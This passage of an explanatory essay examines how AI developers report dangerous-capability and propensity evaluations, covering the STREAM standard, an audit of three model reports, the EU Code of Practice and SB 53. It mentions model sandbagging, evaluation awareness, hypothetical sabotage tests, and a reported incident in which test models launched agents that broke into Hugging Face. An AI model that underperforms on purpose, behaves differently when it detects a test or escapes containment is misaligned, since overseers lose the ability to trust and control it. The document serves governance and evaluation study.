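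If redaction isn't enough, the developer can leave the information out without losing marks, on two conditions. It must state in the model report that it shared this specific information with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute. That party must provide an *attestation*, a statement about the information it has seen.

The value of an attestation depends on what the third party states. If an institute confirms only that it received the prompts, readers learn that someone outside the company could have objected to them, but not that anyone studied them. McCaslin and colleagues want more than confirmation of receipt for elicitation. If a developer can't show how thorough its elicitation was without revealing sensitive methods, they want the third party to attest to its rigour. This requires judging the quality of the test, which STREAM otherwise avoids.

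The developer also decides which details count as sensitive. SecureBio, where two of STREAM's authors worked, has stricter rules for its own published assessments. Developers may ask it to redact confidential business information but cannot remove unfavourable findings, and SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. A similar statement about the effect of redactions would be easy to add to every attestation, and most readers of a redacted report would want one.

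### Can a developer comply without informing anyone?

McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance by removing items whose value to a reader was unclear and making vague questions concrete. For example, they rejected "Does it describe how the test was developed?" in favour of questions about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. This prevents the easiest kind of evasion, since Birch, the imaginary developer that "tested the model extensively", would score 0 on almost every item.

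A developer could still write this:

> A model graded the answers. We did not have time to compare its grades with anyone else's or to run variations on the standard test. The score above is the highest we obtained. We did not check whether the questions had appeared in the training data.

The passage would earn full marks on criterion 2(v-c), which covers checks on a model grader, and on 4(iii), which covers alternative test conditions. It describes poor testing, but it isn't superficial compliance, because readers learn exactly what the developer failed to do. Readers could mistake the marks for grades of the testing itself, but disclosing an unchecked grader earns the same 1 as reporting a grader that three microbiologists checked on 192 responses.

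Other gaps are harder to defend. Full credit requires only "all or most" of the listed information, so a developer could probably still score 1 if it gave and justified a rule-out threshold but didn't say when it chose it. Readers need that date to tell whether the developer picked the threshold to suit the result.

Several items also apply only "where applicable", including those that ask developers to disclose unusual scoring details and how much refusals affected the score. McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored one of these items, and that the omission may then not affect the mark.

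STREAM also scores only the evaluations that appear in a model report. If a developer ran ten benchmarks and published the eight most reassuring, the omission would not lower its scores on those eight. Criterion 6(i) requires a brief description of other important evidence behind the conclusion, but the developer decides what was important. Clinical trial registration addresses part of this problem. STREAM has a weaker version in criterion 6(ii), which requires a developer to state whether it preregistered the results that would have raised its risk rating, but gives full credit even if the answer is no.

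### An audit of three model reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM, so the audit shows what developers disclosed without the standard but can't show whether they would try to game it.

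Two analysts independently marked most evaluations against every applicable criterion, recording the passages they relied on and their reasons for each mark. For lack of time, only one analyst marked the Gemini report. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where possible and otherwise by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the marks. A revised version of the paper, posted five days after the first, added a spreadsheet with the marks and reasons. The procedure was careful, but all three had helped write the standard, and they accept that reasonable readers could disagree with some of the marks.

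The main results use a total of 23 criteria, while the standard has 28. Reed and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it probably comes from the alternatives built into STREAM. Three criteria apply to human graders and three others to a model grader. Likewise, three apply if there is a human baseline and two if there isn't. An evaluation with one kind of grader and a human baseline can therefore face at most

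$$28 - 3 - 2 = 23$$

criteria. A multiple-choice test needs no grader at all, and without a human baseline it faces $28 - 6 - 3 = 19$, which is the number that the auditors give for Gemini's virology test. Some of their other counts fit this explanation less neatly. They list 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI's open-ended test on laboratory protocols, for instance, although it had a human baseline.

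For eight of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully. For another eight, at least one report met it partly but none did so fully, and no report met the other seven even partly. These figures overstate how well any single report did, because they combine the best example of each criterion from any evaluation in any report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for the open-ended protocol test, but only 8 of 22 for its long questions on biological threats. The highest count for any evaluation in the Claude report was 11 of 23, and in the Gemini report it was 5 of 19.

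Encouragingly, the audit shows that the developers could improve their reports a lot by copying each other. On the virology test, Google DeepMind was the only one of the three to give confidence intervals for its scores, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic included. Some of the missing details, such as the number of questions, would take one sentence to add and are often in the benchmark's original paper.

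The Gemini report gave no human baseline, so readers could see that the model did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models, but not whether it was close to expert level. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on three more. The auditors note that one of these comparisons is unfair to the humans, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

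Three of the seven unmet criteria stand out:

- **An example question.** Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge. With no example to look at, readers couldn't tell whether the questions called for simple facts or for detailed planning.
- **A full description of elicitation.** OpenAI stated that it had tried custom training, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant", and warned that its results were a lower bound on what the models could do. Readers couldn't work out from this which methods it had used on which test, or how hard it had tried.
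- **The results that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks. It did not state what combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating.

The gap in elicitation extended beyond these three reports. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) lists two developers that had tested models without safety mitigations. Neither had reported fine-tuning for the specific tasks or field.

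Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold elicitation details because they could help attackers or have commercial value. Developers may also withhold example questions because they could reveal dangerous information or end up in training data. Redaction and attestation would address most of these concerns, and publishing a single question carries little risk of spoiling a benchmark. These reasons don't explain why a developer would not state what evidence would have changed its mind. The auditors suggest that some developers prefer to weigh all the evidence together, which makes it difficult to write firm rules in advance. They recommend that developers publish an indicative set of results anyway, which they could later revise.

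The missing elicitation details matter most when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, as the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's scores under Naptime showed.

### One virology test in two formats

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test shows how one detail, the answer format, can change the conclusion. Its questions cover practical laboratory work, mainly working out why an experiment has failed. Evaluators can have the model either pick the one correct answer from a list (single-select) or identify every correct answer on the list, with no credit for an incomplete set (multiple-response).

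The multiple-response format is much harder to pass by guessing. With five options, a random guess has a 1 in 5 chance of being correct in the single-select format, but only about a 1 in 31 chance in the multiple-response format, where there are $2^5 - 1 = 31$ possible non-empty sets of answers. Partial knowledge also helps less, since a model that identifies one correct answer may still miss another.

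OpenAI used the single-select format for the o3 report. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so a reader would conclude that the new model was no better at virology than the old one. SecureBio later tested both models in the multiple-response format, which it recommends:

| | Single-select | Multiple-response |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

In the harder format, o3 was 9 percentage points ahead. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling, where better models can no longer score higher. If so, the tie is not evidence that the two models are equally capable. However, OpenAI used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions. That could explain part of the drop from 59%, but it is less likely to explain why a gap opened between two models that had tied.

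OpenAI disclosed that it had used 350 questions from SecureBio in the single-select setting, and that every model it tested, including the much older GPT-4o, had beaten the average human score of 40%. A specialist could have inferred that the test was too easy to separate the models, but most readers would have needed OpenAI to point this out, as criterion 2(ii) requires when a developer departs from a benchmark's recommended method. OpenAI could hardly have done so here, because SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out. OpenAI did explain a similar choice for the protocol test, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended answers to make it harder and more realistic.

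A developer could get this wrong in good faith. It could also run a benchmark in both formats and publish only the result that makes its new model look no more dangerous than the last. To guard against such selective reporting, STREAM's appendix gives full credit on criterion 4(iii) only if the developer confirms whether the reported score is the highest, or most worrying, that it obtained under any condition. This wouldn't have helped with the o3 report, where the higher score, 59%, was the less informative one. Readers need the results from both formats to compare models.

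### After spring 2025

The audit covers three reports from a period of about ten weeks, and the auditors chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or too little about these tests to be worth scoring. Reed and colleagues therefore don't present the results as typical of the industry. They also had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed.

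McCaslin and colleagues called their standard version 1 and planned to update it. As of December 2026, there appears to be no version 2 and no second audit using STREAM. Other surveys have used different criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) summarises which methodological details companies disclosed, including their elicitation set-up and baselines.

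Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, used an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models for under $3 in total. They report compliance of 80% for xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and below 60% for most providers. These percentages can't update the STREAM audit, because they cover documentation as a whole, and safety evaluation makes up only 25% of the total score. But the study supports the case for a common format. Across five leading models and 100 smaller model cards, Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section titles, and information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. STREAM's three-page template would spare readers some of this searching.

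Some later documents include details that were often missing in 2025. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and published the dates of its access, which version it tested on each benchmark, and which safeguards were off. The newer version scored 52.0% on the current 322-question virology test, with no refusals. This was higher than the score of any human expert who had taken the test, although experts often answered only some of the questions.

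The SecureBio report also shows why refusals need their own figures. On a test about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. On some other tasks, GPT-5.5 produced a refusal followed by a partly correct answer. A refusal rate alone would have led readers to underestimate how much help the model had provided.

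The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) likewise states that every automated benchmark was run three times on each model, with a limit of 65,536 output tokens per call. It also describes how a separate model classified refusals on several of the biology tests. These examples are encouraging, but another audit would be needed to establish whether reporting has improved generally.

### Which criteria suit tests of propensity

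McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to other dangerous capabilities, such as hacking. They don't say this about propensities, where some of the criteria work well but others would need rewriting.

STREAM's criteria on test construction and grading need the fewest changes. A developer that claims its model does not sabotage research should report the number of scenarios instead of questions, and describe how the grader judged trajectories instead of answers. It should still identify the model version, give the number of runs and disclose any serious disagreement among its staff about the results. An example scenario would be even more useful than an example question, given how much a small change such as renaming a tool altered the results in PropensityBench.

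The rule about reporting the most worrying score also carries over well. If a developer tried five system prompts and saw sabotage under only one, it would have to disclose that result to get full credit. Without the rule, it could publish only the other four results and report that the model showed no sabotage.

Rule-out thresholds are harder. The 60% threshold makes sense because the test is easier than the real task, so a model that fails the test would also fail the task. The equivalent for a propensity would be a scenario so tempting that even a weak tendency would show up, like the choice between pots of $100 and $101. A model that resists a strong temptation should usually resist a mild one of the same kind. But strong temptations tend to look staged, and a model may behave well because it has recognised the test.

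STREAM's approach to safeguards can be misleading when applied to propensities. Testing a "helpful-only" version, one without safety training, makes sense for weapons capabilities because an attacker may find a way around that training. But safety training also shapes how a model tends to behave, so the helpful-only version may have different propensities from the one customers use. Evidence about ordinary use has to come from the released version or one very close to it. Developers should disclose their prompts in full but, for similar reasons, shouldn't assume that more forceful elicitation makes a better test.

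Human baselines are also of limited use. It would be hard to measure how often human researchers secretly corrupt a dataset, and that rate wouldn't be enough to judge whether a model's rate was acceptable. STREAM's alternative, a comparison with other models, is more practical. A developer could compare its new model with the previous one, or with a model deliberately trained to sabotage. The second comparison would also show whether the test can detect sabotage.

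STREAM's most important omission is evaluation awareness. None of its criteria requires a developer to report whether the model recognised that it was in a test. This matters even for capabilities, since a model could deliberately do badly on the test. For propensities, a report could meet all 28 criteria without addressing Barnett and Thiergart's objection to honeypots.

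## The EU Code of Practice: what a Model Report must contain

STREAM is a proposal that developers can ignore. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for many of the same details, but it is meant to help developers comply with the AI Act, a law that the European Commission can enforce with fines. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer commits to writing a Model Report on each of its most advanced models and submitting it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models. The chapter also sets standards for the testing itself, which STREAM deliberately does not cover.

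### Whom the chapter binds

Independent experts drafted the Code over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning dangers specific to the most capable models that could have a significant impact across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute page that reproduces the chapter, the experts who led its drafting say they expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies. They also cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years.

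Developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, and the Code supplies it. Developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until harmonised European standards exist, but under Article 55 only those standards carry a presumption of conformity. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* likewise warns that following the Code doesn't guarantee compliance with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore goes too far in describing the reward for signing as a "presumption of conformity".

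Developers that decline to sign the Code, as Meta announced it would, must show the Commission in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The Code still matters to these developers because the Commission uses it to judge the alternatives they offer, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's obligations have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date, while developers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the obligations during the first year. Since 2 August 2026, as WSGR Data Advisor summarises, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, and in serious cases ask for a model's withdrawal. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide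 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission seems in no hurry to use the harsher powers. In an FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and use formal measures only if those fail. The Office's evaluation unit also had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led the drafting had asked for 100 in the Office's AI safety unit.

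The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th, a Saturday.) One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

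In one incident, two OpenAI models under test launched more than 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported similar events. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office sent both companies further questions on 6 November. The Office asked them to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

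Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls these requests an investigation, but Virkkunen described investigations as a possible later step. The article also reports a legal dispute about whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. A Commission official said it doesn't, unless the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. As of early December 2026, the Office does not appear to have fined any developer under these rules or published a finding on any Model Report.

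### Reasons for going ahead

A Model Report begins with a description of the model (Measure 7.1). The developer must describe the model's architecture and training, each version it will release, and how it intends the model to behave. The description of intended behaviour includes the principles the model should follow, which instructions take priority, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt. Readers can use this description to judge whether a particular behaviour counts as misaligned.

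Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for why the systemic risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and an account of how the developer made the decision to proceed. Alder, the imaginary developer with 300 clean runs, might write:

> We consider the risk of sabotage acceptable because we saw none in 300 test runs and because an engineer approves every change the model makes to our training code. This reasoning would fail if we let the model change that code without approval, or if we learned that it can tell our tests from real work.

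The second sentence gives the Office two things to ask about later. Measure 7.2 covers what could make the developer's conclusion wrong afterwards, while a related criterion in STREAM covers test results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion at the time.

The justification must include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that fail or are bypassed. A developer whose model scores just under a danger threshold therefore can't use the score alone as its justification. In a report published on 3 August 2026, the Office accepted "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Such clauses rely on the argument that a new model adds little risk because competitors have already released equally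 dangerous ones.

The thresholds are in a separate document, the Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses risks and decides which are acceptable. The company must finalise it at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days. This timetable only partly supports CSET's argument that setting criteria in advance prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk when a release is near. Most test results are probably in two weeks before release, so a company could still revise a threshold after seeing them. It would have to explain the revision in a changelog, which makes an opportunistic change easier to spot. But the Framework only has to include a high-level description of the testing, so unlike a good trial registration, it doesn't commit the company to particular tests.

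### All relevant results, and five random samples

Measure 7.3 contains the requirements closest to STREAM's. The developer must report "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". For these evaluations, it must describe the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's behaviour. It must also compare the scores across model versions and test settings and, where applicable, with human scores.

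The word "all" closes a gap in STREAM, which scores only the evaluations a developer chooses to publish. Under the Code, leaving out a relevant result would be a breach. Measure 10.1 gives the Office a way to detect omissions by requiring signatories to keep a detailed description of the evaluations they conducted under the chapter for at least ten years and hand it over on request. However, the developer writes this record itself, and nobody outside holds a copy from before the tests.

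Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that developers don't have to disclose judgement calls such as when to stop testing or what counts as a conclusive evaluation. She is right that the Model Report has no heading for them. But Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment, so the Office could ask why Alder stopped at 300 runs, if it thought to do so.

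For each relevant evaluation, the Code requires the Model Report to include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, which may be full trajectories. The developer must also include any trajectory that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and must provide a larger random sample if the AI Office asks for one.

Five samples are far too few to check a claim that misbehaviour is absent. If a model sabotages its task in a fraction $r$ of runs, the chance that five random trajectories include at least one case is

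$$1 - (1 - r)^5,$$

which is about 5% when $r$ is 1%. The samples are much better at exposing a flaw in the test design. In 12 of Alder's 15 scenarios, the system prompt mentions a supervisor who reviews every change. With equal numbers of runs per scenario, the chance that at least one of the five samples contains that notice is over 99.9%. An official reading them would very probably notice the problem even if Alder had never mentioned it.

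This works only if the selection is random, but the developer makes it, and the Code doesn't specify a procedure, such as letting the Office choose the run numbers. The Office can reduce the problem by requesting a second sample, since hand-picked trajectories would tend to look different from the rest.

Measure 7.3 is less specific than STREAM about numbers. It doesn't mention the number of runs, the uncertainty of the scores or the grader's error rate. A full account of how the developer conducted and scored a test would cover all three, but a vague one might be accepted. GovAI concludes that developers have so much discretion over what they tell the Office about biological risks that their methods, baselines and formats differ, which makes their evaluations hard to compare.

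### Outside reports and updates

The chapter also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that has been through the process, or the developer searched early, for example with a four-week public call, and found no one qualified. If no outside evaluator takes part, Measure 7.4 requires the Model Report to explain why. If outside evaluators do take part, the report must explain why they were chosen and include any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

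How much external evaluators can find out depends on their access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code calls for appropriate access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. The developer must at least describe in its Model Report what access and resources the evaluators received, or have the evaluators tell the Office directly.

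A Model Report can also go out of date. Measure 7.6 requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. For instance, if Alder removes the engineer's approval step, it meets one of the conditions in its report. Other grounds include new tools, further training, better evaluation methods, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. An escape from a test environment could therefore require a developer to revise the report on a model it has already released. If the developer deliberately makes a change that requires an update, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. A developer's most capable models need an updated report every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

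The Office should receive the report by the day of release, but a developer acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it files an interim version on time. That version must contain the reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and any material changes to the wider risk picture (Measure 7.5), such as a new architecture or visible reasoning that humans find harder to read. It doesn't have to contain the evaluation results, so the Office may be without most of the evidence for the developer's reasons for up to three weeks after release.

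### Standards for the testing

Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The chapter's glossary gives examples of how a developer might demonstrate each:

| Quality | Examples in the glossary |
|---|---|
| Internal validity | Large enough samples; statistical significance and power; keeping test data out of training; repeat runs under varied conditions; close inspection of trajectories; agreement between human graders; measuring or reducing the model's ability to evade oversight |
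| External validity | A description of the test environment, how it differs from real use, and how varied it is |
| Reproducibility | Successful repetition by outsiders; secure release of data, code and elicitation methods to the AI Office |

These would make a good checklist for a clean result, but the glossary says only that they "may" show quality, so a developer can leave any of them out and argue that it met the standard by other means. For Alder, the entry on external validity would be the awkward one, because it would have to disclose that most of Alder's scenarios tell the model about a supervisor and then state whether that is true of the model's real work.

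Under the appendix, evaluators, whether staff or outsiders, also need enough computing power, engineering support and time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. They need enough access to the model, including, where appropriate, to its internal activity and to versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. This is guidance, not a fixed minimum, so a developer could defend a shorter period, particularly for a familiar test that needs little adaptation.

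Developers must use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to minimise the risk of missing what the model can do or being deceived by it during the test, for example through *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly). The glossary's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming or otherwise undermining oversight. The Code therefore goes further than STREAM, which has no criterion on evaluation awareness. Since Measure 7.3 requires developers to describe how they met the elicitation standard, a Model Report should include some account of what the developer did about evaluation awareness. However, the Code doesn't require a figure for how often the model recognised the test.

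The definition of elicitation fits capabilities better than propensities. It describes technical work to "systematically enhance" both, so as to measure the full range that the model can probably reach, but enhancing a propensity changes what evaluators want to measure. The appendix also requires evaluators to match the expected conditions of use, including equivalent scaffolds and tools. For a propensity claim, matching those conditions should usually take priority over eliciting the model's full range.

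### Propensities count for less than capabilities

Appendix 1.3.2 lists ten propensities that developers must consider as possible sources of systemic risk:

- misalignment with human intent
- misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
- a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, for example to manipulate or deceive
- a tendency to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or obscure sources
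- discriminatory bias
- unreliable performance
- lawlessness, meaning action without reasonable regard for legal duties or for other people's legally protected interests
- "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to changes in its goals, or "power-seeking"
- "colluding" with other AI systems
- poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems

The list is not exhaustive, and its items vary in breadth and kind. Misalignment with human intent could include most of the other items, while unreliable performance is barely a tendency in the sense that sabotage is. The appendix doesn't explain how to measure any of them. A developer testing for sabotage would probably place it under the first or third item and connect it with loss of control, one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The other three risks are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

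A developer doesn't have to test for a propensity just because it is on the list. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations of the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" (affordances are features of its set-up, such as access to tools), and a signatory could argue that the "and/or" makes capability tests enough. The argument is weak for loss of control, since evaluations must also be appropriate to the risk, and the Code's description of loss of control mentions deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in goals. It is stronger for weapons risks, where the main worry is what a malicious user could get the model to do. Measure 7.1 requires every Model Report to describe the model's propensities, but the description can be high-level and doesn't have to be based on tests.

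The preference for capabilities is clearest in Measure 4.1, which governs how a developer decides that a risk is acceptable. For each of the four mandatory risks, the developer must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and the tiers "may additionally incorporate" propensities. A developer could therefore conclude that the risk of losing control of its model is acceptable because the model can't evade oversight, without relying on evidence about whether it would try.

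This is reasonable for a weak model, since a model that can't carry out sabotage is safe in that respect whatever its tendencies. It also avoids relying on propensity figures, which can change greatly with the scenario. But it stops helping once a model is capable enough to do the harm. The developer then has to argue either that its safeguards would stop the model or that the model wouldn't try, and the Code sets no threshold or minimum standard of evidence for the second argument.

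The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models also treats capabilities more strictly than propensities. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. For propensities, it is enough that there are no known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reason to suspect an increase. A developer that never tested the new model for sabotage might know of no such differences. If the model qualifies, the developer can skip the outside evaluation and the public summary.

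Two other provisions give propensities more weight. Measure 3.5 requires monitoring after release, and its examples include collecting user feedback and monitoring reasoning that outsiders can't see. Digital Magazin reports that the AI Office has told signatories that this monitoring can include analysis of real use, which can inform the risk assessment. Evidence from ordinary use is valuable for a propensity claim because the model's behaviour is less likely to be a response to being tested. Measure 7.3 requires developers to describe the limitations of their safety measures. The Code's example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to identify. If Alder had trained its model on scenarios like the 15 in its test, it should say so in this description, and the clean result would be much weaker evidence.

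### What the public sees, in Europe and California

All of this detail goes to the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires the developer to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. The summary must still include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security measures. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on public scrutiny. STREAM requires all the evidence to be in one document, so such a summary would score badly under it even if the filed report were complete.

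California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) focuses on public disclosure. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU threshold. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. For most developers, the report contains basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains the required information satisfies the reporting requirement.

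| | Model Report for the AI Office | Public summary under the Code | SB 53 report by a large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | All relevant results | High-level description | Summary |
| Elicitation and scoring | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Random samples | At least five per relevant evaluation | Not required | Not required |
| Redactions | Only where national security law requires them | Allowed, with no duty to mark them | Allowed, but the developer must describe and justify them as far as it safely can |

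Birch's two sentences about finding no sabotage might come close to satisfying either public requirement on that subject, but they would fall far short of Measure 7.3. SB 53 does limit such claims by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53's rule on redactions is better for readers than the Code's, because they at least learn that something is missing and why. The Code's advantage is that a regulator sees the evidence. The AI Office is well placed to provide the kind of attestation described in STREAM, by stating publicly that it had read the full report and whether the summary was fair. The chapter doesn't require this, and confidentiality rules limit what the Office could reveal.

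## What outside evaluators are asked to disclose

The Code lets outside evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, but it doesn't specify what they should publish. Government institutes, evaluators and AI developers have written guidance on this since 2025. None of it is binding, and most of it deals with capabilities.

The guidance with the widest government backing comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), covers existing tests that software or another model scores. It excludes propensity evaluations, tests of agents, red-teaming and the interpretation of results. A test for sabotage by an agent is therefore excluded both as a propensity evaluation and as a test of an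 agent. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the Network's next guidance but doesn't mention propensities.

Individual members wrote companion papers. The one on disclosure is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by the Canadian AI Safety Institute at ISED, Canada's industry department.

The Network built on AI 800-2, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to automated benchmarks. NIST calls the guide's contents "preliminary best practices". In July 2026 the Network still linked to the initial public draft, so NIST had probably not issued a final version.

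*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, posted on 29 May 2026, is OpenAI's advice to the people who test its models. The company hopes it will inform official standards. In a later post, *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI cites the playbook and says it has helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn standards into criteria that assessors can check.

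### What the evaluators ran

Evaluators who follow the Network's guidance write down a great deal:

| Subject | What to document or keep |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the test should measure, decided in advance; what it leaves out; why the chosen benchmark fits |
| Model | The version, and the company serving it, since two providers can run the same model with different capabilities |
| Settings | Sampling parameters, reasoning effort, and whether safeguards were on, with reasons; any attempts to get round them |
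| Elicitation | Each change to the prompts or settings, why the evaluators made it and what effect it had, including settings they discarded |
| Scoring | The number of attempts per question, the metric, and how it combines repeated attempts |
| Logs | Full inputs and outputs for the model and any model grader, labelled as debugging, development or final runs |

Most of these entries are for the evaluators' own records. The guidance explicitly calls for reporting on only a few points: the purpose, the reasoning effort, the uncertainty of the scores, and any statement by the model suggesting that it recognised the test. An evaluator could therefore follow it closely and still publish very little. But the records would help anyone who later saw them. For example, the labels on the logs would show whether the evaluators did three "final" runs and reported only one.

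The Canadian paper is stricter about publication. ISED wants evaluators to be transparent by default and to disclose at least the purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. When a model does the grading, the method includes the grader's version and prompt.

Describing a test's purpose includes saying what kind of use it represents, because the same result can be reassuring for one kind of use and not for another. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, someone who asks once will probably get no answer, but someone who rephrases the request 200 times has about a $1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$ chance of getting one, if the attempts are independent.

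Elicitation can also inflate a score. Suppose evaluators try 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and that each prompt would average 50% in the long run. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will reach about 59% by luck. The Network calls this kind of error one of the most common and consequential in elicitation. It recommends exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the set, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

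Splitting the questions between tuning and the final test makes the final score less precise. With only 25 questions left for the final test, a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 68%. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and the number of questions matters more. Tuning and scoring on the same questions also tends to make a model look more capable than it is, which is a bigger problem for ranking models than for claiming that one of them lacks a dangerous capability.

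The Network's glossary describes preregistration as best practice and defines it as agreeing on the experiments and a draft report before setting up the model for testing. The definition doesn't require evaluators to file a dated copy with anyone, so outsiders couldn't compare the plan with the results the way Goldacre and colleagues did for clinical trials.

OpenAI's advice on elicitation depends on what the evaluators want to claim. To estimate what a model can do, they should use the strongest credible scaffold (OpenAI calls it a "harness") and budget. To compare models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack the relevant adversary could manage. Reports should state which of these claims the test supports and describe the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks on validity.

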